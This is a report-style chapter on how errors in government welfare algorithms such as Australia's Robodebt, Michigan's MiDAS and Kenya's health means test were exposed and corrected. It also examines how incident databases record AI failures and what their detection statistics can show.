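Most of the agencies described so far lacked money, staff or access to their own software, but the Australian department behind the Robodebt scheme had all three. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Department of Human Services used tax records to accuse people of having received too much in welfare benefits. Its own staff devised the scheme, and several of its lawyers and compliance officers found the errors.

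Robodebt applied a fixed rule and used no machine learning. Its formula was unsuitable from the start for anyone with irregular earnings, so its errors were not caused by drift. The Federal Court judge who approved a new settlement in June 2026 put the unlawful debts at no less than A$1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people (Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

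### How averaging produced false debts

Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The department averaged the income in a person's tax records over a longer period and compared the result with the fortnightly income the person had reported.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and then loses her job. She claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports that she has no income. To keep the sums short, suppose also that the benefit is $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100. (Australia's real rules are more complicated.)

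| While she is on the benefit | True figures | Figures averaged over the year |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | $0 | $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $600 | $600 − 0.5 × $900 = $150 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | $600 | $600 |
| Overpayment in 13 fortnights | $0 | 13 × $450 = $5,850 |

The tax record and her own report are both accurate, but the formula still gives her a debt of $5,850. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings. Before Robodebt, officials had used it fairly rarely, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the average was realistic.

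The scheme also moved the burden of proof to the woman. She could avoid the debt by showing what she had earned in each fortnight, but if she did not explain the discrepancy, the department decided that she owed the money. In a 2015 pilot with 2,600 people, about 60% did not respond when the department tried to contact them, far more than assumed in the budget. Like the blanks in PEPFAR's database, a missing reply can have many causes, such as an old address or an illness, but the department treated it as grounds for a debt.

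### Five years of warnings

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, traced who knew about the problems and when. The table draws mainly on the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*. Social Services was the department responsible for welfare policy and law, and Human Services made the payments and collected the debts.

| Date | Warning | Who received it | What followed |
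|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | An internal analysis found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from manual calculations. | Human Services | Work on the proposal sped up. |
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers advised that averaged debts might be inconsistent with the law. | Social Services, which raised the problem with Human Services in January 2015 | Human Services cut the references to averaging from its draft brief. |
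| Early 2016 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned that staff lacked the information to investigate discrepancies properly. | Her managers, and in January 2017 the department's secretary (its top official) | The secretary did not engage with her concerns. |
| From December 2016 | Recipients complained in large numbers. | Human Services and the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government | The Ombudsman opened an investigation. |
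| Early 2017 | Journalists reported on false debts. | Human Services and its minister, Alan Tudge | The department repeated its talking points, and the government singled out some complainants in the media. |
| Early 2017 | A Senate committee held an inquiry. | Parliament | The scheme continued. |
| March 2017 | A tribunal ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. | Human Services | The department neither appealed nor stopped averaging. |
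| April 2017 | The Ombudsman criticised the scheme's planning and communication. | Both departments | Both cited the report to defend the scheme. |
| July 2017 | The barrister Peter Hanks set out the legal objections at a conference. | The secretary, who got a summary that evening | She did nothing of substance. |
| August 2018 | A law firm, Clayton Utz, sent draft advice on whether averaging was lawful. | Social Services | The department paid the bill but never had the advice finalised. |
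| February and June 2019 | Two recipients sued in the Federal Court. | Human Services | The government tried to avoid a ruling on averaging. |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, gave an opinion on averaging. | The new secretary | The minister learned of it five weeks later, and averaging as the sole basis for debts ended in November. |

The Royal Commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017. Most of the people it harmed were harmed after that, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Acting on the warnings then would have spared most of them.

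### Where did correction stop?

By early 2017, Human Services had completed the first three of the six steps from a fault to its repair. It had signals, staff who noticed them, and a diagnosis that pointed to averaging. It was also able to turn averaging off. From February to August 2017 it suspended averaging for people who had received a first letter but had not finished their review, and then resumed it.

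The expected savings were a large part of the reason Robodebt continued. The 2015 budget counted on saving $1.7 billion over five years from the package that contained it, and later measures raised the target. Anyone who stopped the scheme would have had to explain a budget shortfall. The Royal Commission found that, given the focus on savings, "it was never an option to stop". Tudge believed that Cabinet's decision required him to carry out the scheme, though the Commission thought he could still have investigated and raised his concerns.

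The time pressure had started earlier. In 2014 Tenille Collins, an assistant director, had reservations about putting forward a proposal that nobody had tested with policy, legal or outside experts (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). A director shared her doubts but felt he had to go ahead.

Tudge made changes in 2017, including a manual step before the department calculated an averaged debt, but the staff who carried out that step were still working with averaged income. Human review is unlikely to correct an automated decision if the reviewer has to use the same rule and data.

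The public argument about accuracy also overlooked the false debts that nobody had managed to disprove. About 80% of the first letters sent in the second half of 2016 ended in a debt. Critics called the other 20% an error rate, which the department denied. But those letters had at least reached people who could explain the discrepancy, and the false debts that remained were all among the 80%. To count them, the department would have had to recalculate a random sample of finished debts from payslips, much as it had compared averaged and manual debts in 2014.

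Even when the same agency keeps running a system, its officials change, and a warning can evidently get lost when one takes over from another. Renée Leon became secretary of Human Services in September 2017, having played no part in designing the scheme. She asked her chief counsel more than once whether it was lawful, and the counsel assured her that it was. At Social Services, the acting manager who had ordered the Clayton Utz advice said she had told her successor about it. He did not recall this, and the Royal Commission believed him.

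### Tribunal rulings as an error signal

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, since replaced, was an independent body that could reconsider government decisions. On 8 March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaged tax data were not enough to establish a debt. He directed Human Services to recalculate using fortnightly salary records, which it had the legal power to obtain.

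A department lawyer saw no grounds to appeal Carney's ruling. The official in charge of internal reviews later admitted that she had never read it, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). The department accepted defeat in cases like this one but kept averaging everyone else's income. It considered this justified because not every tribunal member agreed with Carney. Any such disagreement was a good reason to appeal and settle the question.

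An appeal would also have made the argument public. The tribunal did not publish first-level welfare rulings, but second-level cases would have become public, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. Human Services also did not tell other tribunal members about the cases it had lost and not appealed. A recipient who challenged a debt in 2018 therefore had to argue the case from the beginning, perhaps without knowing that someone else had already won with the same argument.

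Tribunal rulings give an agency ground truth with little extra work, because a qualified person has already decided the case again, with evidence from the recipient, and given reasons. But the people who appeal are likely to be those with better records, more time or a lawyer. The share of appeals an agency loses is therefore a poor estimate of its overall error rate, and a lack of appeals does not show that its decisions are right.

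But a single ruling can expose a faulty rule. Carney's objection applied to every debt that rested on averaging alone, so the department could have searched its records for those debts. Finding every affected case is harder with a trained model. If a tribunal finds that a fraud score was wrong about one seasonal worker, an analyst still has to work out whether the model is wrong about seasonal workers in general.

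The Royal Commission recommended creating a system to bring significant rulings to senior officials and publishing important first-level decisions. Both are sensible, but neither would force an official to apply a ruling to similar cases.

### What the Ombudsman was told

The Ombudsman had the best chance of ending the scheme early. The office opened its investigation on 10 January 2017 and asked for documents, including legal advice (Commonwealth Ombudsman, *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2023).

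Social Services already had the unfavourable advice from 2014. In January 2017 it obtained new advice, from one of the same lawyers, that defended averaging as a last resort. The Royal Commission found that this second advice was wrong. In February a deputy secretary decided to send the Ombudsman the new advice without the old. When the Ombudsman's office asked further questions, the department falsely replied that Human Services had adjusted the scheme to meet its concerns.

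It isn't entirely clear what the Ombudsman's office eventually received. The Attorney-General's Department mentions an attachment of 1 March that combined the two pieces of advice. But Louise Macleod, a former senior assistant ombudsman, testified that she had not seen 2014 emails about the legal problems. She said the office would have publicly called for an end to the scheme if it had had that advice, according to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023). Hindsight may have made her more certain than she would have been in 2017.

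The Ombudsman's office also made mistakes. It did not get independent legal advice, and it did not use its powers to compel answers when the documents it received were plainly incomplete. Its report avoided the question of legality and did not adequately examine whether the debts were accurate. The Royal Commission found that this gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy" (quoted in The Canberra Times, *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*). In 2019 the office drafted a section on legality for a second report, but removed it after Leon objected. A weak external review can be worse than none, because an agency can use it to answer the next complaint.

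### The cost, the compensation and the blame

The Royal Commission estimated that the scheme saved $406 million instead of the budgeted $4.77 billion, and cost $971 million to run, suspend and wind back. That is a net loss of about $565 million. The loss to recipients is harder to quantify. The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men caught up in the scheme who had died by suicide, and was confident there had been other such deaths.

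The sixth step, redress for those harmed, is still under way. A first settlement in 2021 provided about $112 million. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen. These supported a new claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly acted unlawfully. The government agreed to pay up to $548.5 million more, with $475 million for compensation and the rest for legal and administrative costs. This would roughly double the net loss.

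About 125,000 people have registered, according to SBS. They can ask for an individual assessment or choose a fixed payment, which is $1,000 or $1,750 depending partly on whether the government took money from them. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* says payments should begin before the end of 2026. Beach expects the last individual claims to be paid by the end of July 2028, almost nine years after averaging stopped. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reports that the company that funded the lawsuit has appealed over its share.

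Findings about individuals also took years. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* concluded that two of the six people referred by the Royal Commission had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that one of them had intentionally misled the Ombudsman by leaving out the 2014 legal advice. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who as a minister had taken the proposal to Cabinet in 2015. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the anti-corruption commission blamed failings in the departments for Morrison not realising that the advice was misleading. The Royal Commission had been harsher, finding that he allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask an obvious question. The two findings are compatible, since a minister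 can fail to ask a question without being corrupt.

### Would better monitoring have prevented it?

One reading of Robodebt is that it was a failure of law and politics, so no technical monitoring would have helped. There are good reasons for this reading. The department had an alarming accuracy figure before the scheme started and went ahead anyway. When the consultancy PwC had nearly finished a critical report in 2017, the secretary decided the department should not receive it. Officials who ignored those findings could probably have ignored a monthly dashboard too.

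Accuracy checks would also have missed that the government had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaging alone, even where the amount was correct. Identifying that problem required legal expertise, and the lawyers had identified it in 2014.

Monitoring could still have made a difference. The worst figures stayed inside the department, while Leon, later ministers and the Ombudsman relied on its assurances. Suppose an independent body had recalculated twenty averaged debts from payslips in early 2017 and published the results. If the 2014 analysis was a fair guide, about nineteen would have changed. Some differences might have been small, but the department would have found it much harder to keep arguing about the 20% of letters that led to no debt. The government might still have held out for a while, as it did through months of bad press. My guess is that the scheme would have ended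 earlier, though monitoring probably would not have prevented it.

The Royal Commission seems to have taken a similar view. It made recommendations on legal advice and honesty, and also proposed a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions and a legal duty on officials to help the Ombudsman. Someone would still need to act on the body's findings, ideally under a rule for stopping the system that everyone had agreed on before any savings were at stake.

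Robodebt is a single case, and it is famous because correction failed. Errors that agencies fix quietly within a week do not lead to royal commissions, so the case cannot show how often detection leads to correction. It does show that ample local capacity is not enough. Capacity still matters, because the scheme ended only after lawsuits, and a country with fewer lawyers and weaker courts might have taken longer to end it. Where outsiders built the welfare system, they can also be blamed for its errors.

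Robodebt's arithmetic was unusually easy to check. A recipient with a year of payslips could show where the false income came from. Someone given a high score by a fraud model may have no comparable way to prove it wrong, so they may depend much more on the agency to look for the error.

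## Who corrected welfare algorithms built by contractors and donors?

Government officials devised Robodebt themselves, but many governments get their welfare algorithms at least partly from outsiders, such as software companies, consultancies or development banks. Lawsuits, audits or journalism give some idea of who found and who corrected the errors in six of these systems, none of which is a modern language model. The six are in Michigan, Arkansas, Rotterdam, Jordan, the Indian state of Telangana and Kenya.

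### Michigan's overnight fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. It cost $47 million, according to a Guardian report in the AI Incident Database. FAST Enterprises, a Colorado software company, configured the program, and CSG, a Chicago consultancy, advised the agency and managed the project.

MiDAS compared the wages employers reported with what people had claimed, and sent the claimant a questionnaire if the two didn't match. It treated anyone who failed to answer within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, as having lied on purpose. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same effect, even if the person also indicated a mistake. The system then demanded the money back, plus a penalty of two to four times the amount. If the person did not appeal within 30 days or pay, the agency could take their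 tax refunds and part of their wages. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" when it described this process in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*.

Patti Jo Cahoo, who brought the case with four other claimants, had stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. By the time the questionnaire reached her online account in 2014, she was deleting some of the agency's emails. In 2015 the agency treated her failure to respond as fraud and charged her $7,095 plus a $28,380 penalty. An examiner had opened her case, and an agency witness believed that examiners had also decided it. Either way, staff had to apply the same rules as the software.

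An agency witness testified that the agency alone controlled those rules, which FAST then coded. CSG recommended that, when nobody supplied better figures, the agency spread a person's earnings evenly over a period, much as Robodebt did. It also wanted staff to be less reluctant to find fraud. But it advised that an examiner should review each decision the software recommended, and that the form should make clear that a reply was mandatory. The agency adopted the income spreading but neither safeguard.

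CSG's chief executive said the company had no power to set policy, choose the rules or operate the software. Both companies argued that the claimants' losses could not be traced to them. The court found the connection sufficient to let the case continue because the companies had worked so closely with the agency. The agency's supervisors later won on appeal. According to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the claimants had not shown that the procedures violated any clearly established law.

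### How Michigan reopened its cases

The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, 22 months after launch. By then a local television station was reporting on innocent people who faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars. The state's auditor general published a critical report in April 2016, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The report came too late to prompt the switch-off, but it added to the pressure on the agency to explain its accusations properly.

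Switching off the automation did not undo existing fraud findings. To settle a separate lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, the state agreed to suspend collection under the automated system and review the fraud findings it had made while the automation was running. Michigan also passed a law against finding fraud solely because a computer had identified a discrepancy.

The agency's reviews produced two very different error rates. The Associated Press (2017) reported that one review found 93% of the computer's determinations were wrong. The other covered about 28,000 fraud cases from 2013 to 2015, and the agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed so far that year. Both figures concern the finding of fraud, so they would count someone who had received too much money by mistake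 as wrongly accused. Even the lower rate is appalling for a decision that can cost someone five times what they received.

In *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (August 2017), the agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. That is a far better outcome than most people in the other five cases have had, but the refunds still depended on reaching the people who were owed them. When the agency mailed one of the five claimants a new decision in October 2016, the letter came back undelivered, as several earlier letters to her had.

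The public never got a full explanation of the false fraud findings. Government Technology reported that appeal rulings and internal records suggested errors had arisen in some data during its transfer to MiDAS from a 30-year-old mainframe, but officials would neither confirm nor deny this. It is therefore unclear how many false findings came from bad data and how many came from the rule that treated a failure to respond as fraud.

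### Dependence on the contractor

Michigan's agency could decide the rules but relied on FAST to program them. During the pandemic, the state asked the company for more than 150 changes, including some to fraud management and the automatic messages to claimants. The state kept extending the contract a year at a time, once for $4.28 million, and was poorly placed to replace the company when the latest extension ran out in August 2021, according to Bridge Michigan (2021).

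The state chose Deloitte to build a replacement in November 2022 (*Unemployment agency chooses Deloitte to replace UIA's aging computer system*, 2022). The agency's *MiUI Unemployment Update* said that the tax half of the new system was live and that the benefits half would follow later in 2026. By then, eleven years will have passed since the agency switched off the automatic fraud decisions.

Meanwhile, MiDAS had begun to penalize fraud too lightly. A later state audit found that the agency had undercalculated fraud penalties about half the time and had not programmed its fraud software correctly, Michigan Capitol Confidential reported. In a sample of 25 cases, 84% had a missing or wrong penalty. These errors were much less cruel than accusing innocent people, but they suggest that the agency still wasn't routinely checking finished cases against its own rules.

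### Court orders in Arkansas and Telangana

The algorithm in Arkansas came from InterRAI, a non-profit coalition of health researchers that licenses its assessment tools to software vendors. The state's Department of Human Services had used an assessment tool since 2013 to decide who qualified for care at home. In January 2016, according to the department's *Court Ordered Information*, it also began using the algorithm to set how many hours of help people received with tasks such as dressing and bathing. Nurses had previously used their judgement to set the hours. About 8,800 people were in the programme.

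Recipients sued within four months, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. In a second case, people with severe disabilities alleged that the algorithm had cut their own hours by an average of 43%. The state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in their favour, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). Officials replied that the new assessment was more objective and that many people had gained hours. Recipients countered that the state could not produce data on increases or cuts, according to the University of Michigan IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*. Without those data, neither side could establish how often the algorithm was wrong.

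In May 2018 a judge barred the department from using the algorithm because it had not given the public adequate notice of the change. A week later he ordered it to stop again, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018) reported. The federal agency that co-funds the programme refused to let nurses set the hours instead. It had approved no alternative to the algorithm, and one of its officials wrote that it would not accept "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to *DHS told to apply disabled-care tool* in the same newspaper.

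The department then adopted an emergency rule that let it keep using the same formula. The state's Supreme Court held by five votes to two that this complied with the judge's order, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The lawsuit had corrected how the department adopted the algorithm, but the hours the algorithm produced stayed much the same. By 2019 the department was using another assessment tool, and recipients were suing over that too. KHOZ's *Lawsuit for in-home care in Arkansas, including Yellville woman, continues* describes a woman whose care the department ended on the day it received her appeal.

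In Telangana, a court ordered something much closer to full redress. The state uses a system called Samagra Vedika to check welfare eligibility. Its core is entity resolution, software that decides which records in different databases belong to the same person. Amnesty International (2024) identifies the supplier as Posidex Technologies, an Indian company. If the software links a poor family to somebody else's car, the family looks too rich for subsidised food. This happened to a widow named Bee when the system wrongly matched her late husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, with Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car.

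Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food security cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 new applications, all without notice, according to an investigation by the Reporters' Collective carried by the Pulitzer Center. The government initially claimed that everyone excluded was fraudulent and that excluding them had saved a lot of money. The reporters found that faulty data had caused several thousand wrongful exclusions. The true number could be much higher, because few of those affected would have known which record to challenge.

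In April 2022 the Supreme Court of India (2022) ordered the state to make field checks on every cancelled ration card. A lower court had dismissed the case because the pandemic lockdown was over. The order rightly put the burden on the state instead of on card holders, because the state had cancelled the cards without hearing them. But individual redress was slow. In November 2023 the state's High Court ruled that two of the women who had gone to court were eligible for food, and they then had to wait for new cards, according to The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead*. Two months later the state was using the same technology to process new applications, as South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reported. Posidex did not respond to The Reporters' Collective, or to Amnesty before Amnesty published its findings.

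### What outsiders could test in Rotterdam and Jordan

The consultancy Accenture built a model for Rotterdam that gave each of the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients a risk score, which officials used when deciding whom to investigate for fraud. The city paused the model in 2021, after government-backed auditors found that people could not tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data could bias its results, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city did not wait for an exact error rate, which seems sensible when the scores help decide whose homes and bank accounts investigators examine.

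Two years later, WIRED and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023) explained the faults more fully. They obtained the model and its training data, and found that the model discriminated by ethnicity and gender. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, told them that its predictions were essentially "random guessing". *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) recounts that the journalists used freedom-of-information laws to get the data, but that officials sent some of the key information by accident. The pause protected future recipients but did not by itself help people the city had already investigated.

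In Jordan, outsiders had much less to work with. The country's National Aid Fund runs Takaful, a programme that began in 2019 with World Bank support and pays about $56 to $192 a month, according to CHRGJ (2024), a human rights centre at New York University. An algorithm screens out families that do not meet the basic conditions, then ranks the rest by 57 indicators, such as household size and car or livestock ownership. In June 2023, Human Rights Watch reported that this process denied some people in need their right to social security. For example, the owners of very modest businesses could miss out.

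Human Rights Watch relied on interviews and World Bank documents, which are good evidence of how a struggling family can rank too high but cannot show what share of families this happens to. The budget may also explain some of the exclusion, because even a perfect ranking would leave out poor families if the money ran out. According to Human Rights Watch, the Bank acknowledges problems with this kind of targeting but believes better technology will make it more accurate and efficient. Having people who don't know the scores visit a random sample of rejected families would help test that belief.

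### Kenya's health premiums

Kenya's Social Health Authority (SHA) took over the country's public health insurance in October 2024. Employers deduct 2.75% of salaried workers' pay. But 83% of the workforce is in the informal economy, which has few reliable income records. SHA predicts the income of these workers' households from 43 facts, such as the type of roof and toilet and whether the home has a radio. It then charges them 2.75% of the predicted income, with a minimum of 300 shillings (about $2.30) a month.

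SHA published a formula in March 2024 but not its inputs. When journalists asked for the details in August 2025, it did not respond until the Ombudsman ordered it to. It then disclosed the variables and the survey used to train the model, though not the weight of each variable. Lighthouse Reports used these to rebuild the model, training it on 80% of the households in the survey and testing it on the rest.

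The rebuilt model overestimated the consumption of 80% of the poorest households. It also placed 39% of the poorest two-fifths of households above that group. The main reason is the method, linear regression, which gives each household roughly the average for households that look like it. The very poorest mostly live on less than that average. The size of the effect depends on R², the share of the variation in consumption that the model explains. On the logarithmic scale that the model uses, the average relationship is roughly:

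$$\text{predicted distance from the mean} \approx R^2 \times \text{true distance from the mean}$$

The model's R² was 0.46 for rural households and 0.66 for urban ones. If a rural family consumes a quarter as much as a typical one, the model would on average put it at 0.25 to the power of 0.46, or about 53% of the typical level, which is about twice what the family really has. For an equally poor urban family, the figure would be about 40%. These overestimates follow from the model's limited predictive power, rather than from a mistake that another engineer could simply fix.

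These errors do not always raise the bill, because every household with a predicted income below about 10,900 shillings a month pays the same 300-shilling minimum. The 80% is therefore an upper limit on the share of the poorest that the rebuilt model would overcharge. SHA's own model may also differ from the rebuilt one, and people may answer SHA's online form differently than they answered the survey.

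The designers knew that the model would overcharge some poor households. David Khaoya, a health economist who advised the ministry in 2023 while working for Palladium, a USAID-funded consultancy, told The Elephant's *Hiding Behind AI* (2026) that the government had to choose between this and undercharging some rich households. It chose to overcharge the poor, reasoning that a rich person with a low bill would never report it, whereas a poor person with a high bill could appeal. This makes the poorest people responsible for finding the model's errors. Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) describes a pregnant woman in Nairobi whose appeal was rejected by the automated line without a reason.

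Before the launch, SHA also received a written warning from IDinsight, a data consultancy it had hired to evaluate the model. IDinsight called the model "inequitable, particularly for low-income households" and said that the survey was out of date. It proposed adjustments that it expected to improve predictions for low-income households by 7%, but it did not guarantee a better model overall. When the journalists tested the adjusted version, it placed 47% of households in the right band, compared with 54% for the original. IDinsight replied that it had provided technical recommendations and new data, and that continuously improving the model was outside its remit. An unnamed source told the journalists that the World Bank and the International Labour Organization had also warned that the model would handle irregular earnings poorly.

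It isn't clear which version SHA runs. According to IDinsight's report, SHA's staff and Safaricom, a Kenyan telecoms company, were responsible for implementing the changes. Neither answered questions about whether they had done so, and in November 2025 SHA described the old model as the one in use.

SHA defended the tool in May 2026 by saying that 92% of informal households were assessed at 850 shillings a month or less, as Nyambura (2026) reported in *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*. This does not answer the criticism, because the 92% includes any family that should pay 300 shillings but is billed 800. SHA's argument that the old flat fee was regressive, which Bosire reported in *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions*, is better. Rich and poor informal workers alike paid 500 shillings, so a household that now pays 300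 is better off. SHA also promised to refine the tool as it collects more data, which would help new applicants more than people who have already overpaid or gone without cover.

Another obstacle is that the state does not own the digital system around the means test. Auditor-General Nancy Gathungu found that a private consortium keeps the intellectual property, according to Citizen Digital's *State sinks Ksh.104.8B into SHA system it neither owns nor controls*. She also found that the contract bars government health agencies from accessing or modifying the system (Capital FM, 2025). If this restriction covers the means test, SHA may need the consortium's help even to lower a family's bill. The consortium also receives 2.5% of every contribution (The Star, 2025), so any correction that reduced premiums would slightly reduce its income.

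The means test was still in use in November 2026, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), a guide by the fact-checkers Africa Check. President William Ruto had just told parliament that 33.7 million people were registered. In its report for March, SHA counted 4.78 million active contributors among 4.2 million formal and 12.6 million informal principal members. If all the formal members were paying, fewer than 600,000 of the informal members were. Unaffordable premiums are a likely reason, though some people may see little point in paying until they fall ill.

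### Was the builder's absence to blame?

There is no good evidence in any of the six cases that the harm began because the builder had left. FAST was still changing MiDAS during the pandemic, and the Reporters' Collective describes Posidex as running Samagra Vedika for the state. In Kenya, the USAID-funded advice and IDinsight's warning both came before the launch, months before the US aid cuts.

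Most of the harm came from rules or data that were wrong from the start. Michigan treated a failure to respond as fraud, Kenya used a formula that pulls everyone's estimate towards the average, and Telangana accepted false matches between people with similar names. A builder that stayed for ten years and kept the software running exactly as designed would not have prevented this harm.

The agencies in Michigan and Arkansas took judgement away from people who might have noticed that a result was absurd, which is different from cutting jobs. Hiring more nurses in Arkansas in 2018 would not have restored anyone's hours, because the federal funder would not let nurses set them. An extra examiner in Michigan could have done little while the rules required a finding of fraud.

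An agency depends most on the outside builder when it wants to change the system. Michigan needed FAST to make its 150 changes, and the company was still available to make them for a fee. An agency whose implementer has left would need the same changes but have nobody to ask for them.

| System | Outside builder or funder | Who exposed the error, and when | Measured error | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
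| MiDAS, Michigan | FAST and CSG | Claimants, reporters and courts, within about two years | 93% of computer-made fraud findings in one review | Automation off, old cases reviewed, over $20.8 million in refunds |
| Home-care hours, Arkansas | InterRAI | Recipients, who sued within four months | No overall rate | Department adopted a new rule and kept the formula, then changed tools |
| Risk scores, Rotterdam | Accenture | Auditors by 2021, reporters in 2023 | No single rate | Model paused in 2021 |
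| Takaful, Jordan | World Bank | Human Rights Watch, after four years | No overall rate | Algorithm still in use in 2023 |
| Samagra Vedika, Telangana | Posidex | Card holders, lawyers and reporters, over several years | Several thousand wrongful exclusions | Court ordered field checks of all cancelled cards |
| SHA means test, Kenya | USAID-funded adviser and a private consortium | Consultants before launch, reporters in 2026 | 39% of the poorest two-fifths placed too high, in a rebuilt model | SHA promised refinements |

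People know about these six systems because they harmed many people and somebody had the time, money or legal skill to pursue the cases. We can't tell from these cases how often contractor-built systems fail, or how often agencies correct them without a dispute. Courts and journalists play a large role here partly because of how the cases came to light.

They are more useful as evidence of what can happen after someone has exposed an error. Two of the six governments, Michigan and Telangana, agreed or were ordered to review old decisions on a large scale, in both cases after a lawsuit.

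## Who notices AI incidents, and where do the reports go?

Claimants, journalists and auditors exposed most of the errors in the six welfare systems, and outsiders also seem to find most of the AI failures that become public. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) analyses 480 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. Internal monitoring had detected 24 of them (5%), and journalists, users, researchers, regulators or courts had brought the rest to light.

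Only cases that became public could be counted, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that organisations cannot find their own mistakes.

### What can the 95% figure support?

Mumtaz and her colleagues started with 1,365 records. They kept those from 2020 to 2026 that concerned oversight after deployment, and removed those about scams, impersonation, misinformation and copyright disputes. They then searched the reports for keywords. For example, they counted words about recalls, suspensions or shutdowns as evidence that somebody had withdrawn the system.

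Keyword coding is quick but crude. A report might contain the word "suspended" because an office suspended someone's benefits. A news story about a wrongful arrest is unlikely to mention the police force's monitoring plan, even if there is one. The study leaves comparing its coding with expert judgement to future research.

Its most striking result is that 87.5% of the internally detected incidents at least partly met the monitoring requirement in the EU's AI Act, compared with 5.3% of the others. This result is partly circular because the coding for that requirement used how an incident was detected as evidence of monitoring, so internally detected incidents were bound to score well.

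The selection bias matters more for the 95% figure. Journalists seldom hear about a fault that an engineer notices and fixes within days. Suppose staff find 800 of 1,000 faults and outsiders find the other 200. If 1% of the faults found by staff and 75% of those found by outsiders become public, a database would contain 8 faults found by staff and 150 found by outsiders. Outsiders would have found 95% of the faults in the database, although staff found 80% of all faults. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

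A case can also look external because managers ignored their own staff's warnings, as they did with Robodebt, until journalists reported the same errors.

Companies' internal records show a different pattern. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors presumably caught the rest. Many of those incidents were probably outages or slow responses, which software detects much more easily than a wrongly refused pension.

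The 95% figure is therefore good evidence of how AI failures become public, but poor evidence of how many faults internal monitoring catches. An agency that loses its internal monitoring at handover will depend even more on outside complaints, so it needs a way to receive them.

### How cases get into the databases

The AI Incident Database relies on people to send in reports, mostly news articles. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents and 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors happen to read about an incident and submit the article, and human editors decide whether it belongs in the database. In *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), one contributor said they stopped looking for more articles about an incident when they found nothing new or ran out of time.

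The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a more automated database. Language models sort groups of news articles into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to an incident) and unrelated news. The database had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards at the time of Mengesha's count. It may record the same incident twice if articles about it appear more than four days apart. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for 2025 US cases of chatbots encouraging or failing to discourage self-harm, they got 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general articles, three individual cases remained.

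Both databases, and a third called AIAAIC, rely mainly on English-language sources, according to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026). *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that 60% of AIAAIC's incidents came from three countries. Slow harms are also easy to miss, because a newspaper is far more likely to cover a robotaxi crash than a formula that underpays 5,000 families by a few dollars a month.

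### Why a rising count may not mean rising risk

The number of reports depends on how much people use a system, how often it causes harm, and how often somebody reports the harm:

$$\text{reports} = \text{use} \times \text{harm rate} \times \text{share reported}$$

The invented figures below show how misleading the total can be.

| Situation | Clinics using the tool | Harmful errors per clinic | Share reported | Reports |
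|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year of the project | 100 | 20 | 10% | 200 |
| The tool improves and spreads | 300 | 10 | 10% | 300 |
| The tool gets worse after the reviewers leave | 100 | 40 | 1% | 40 |

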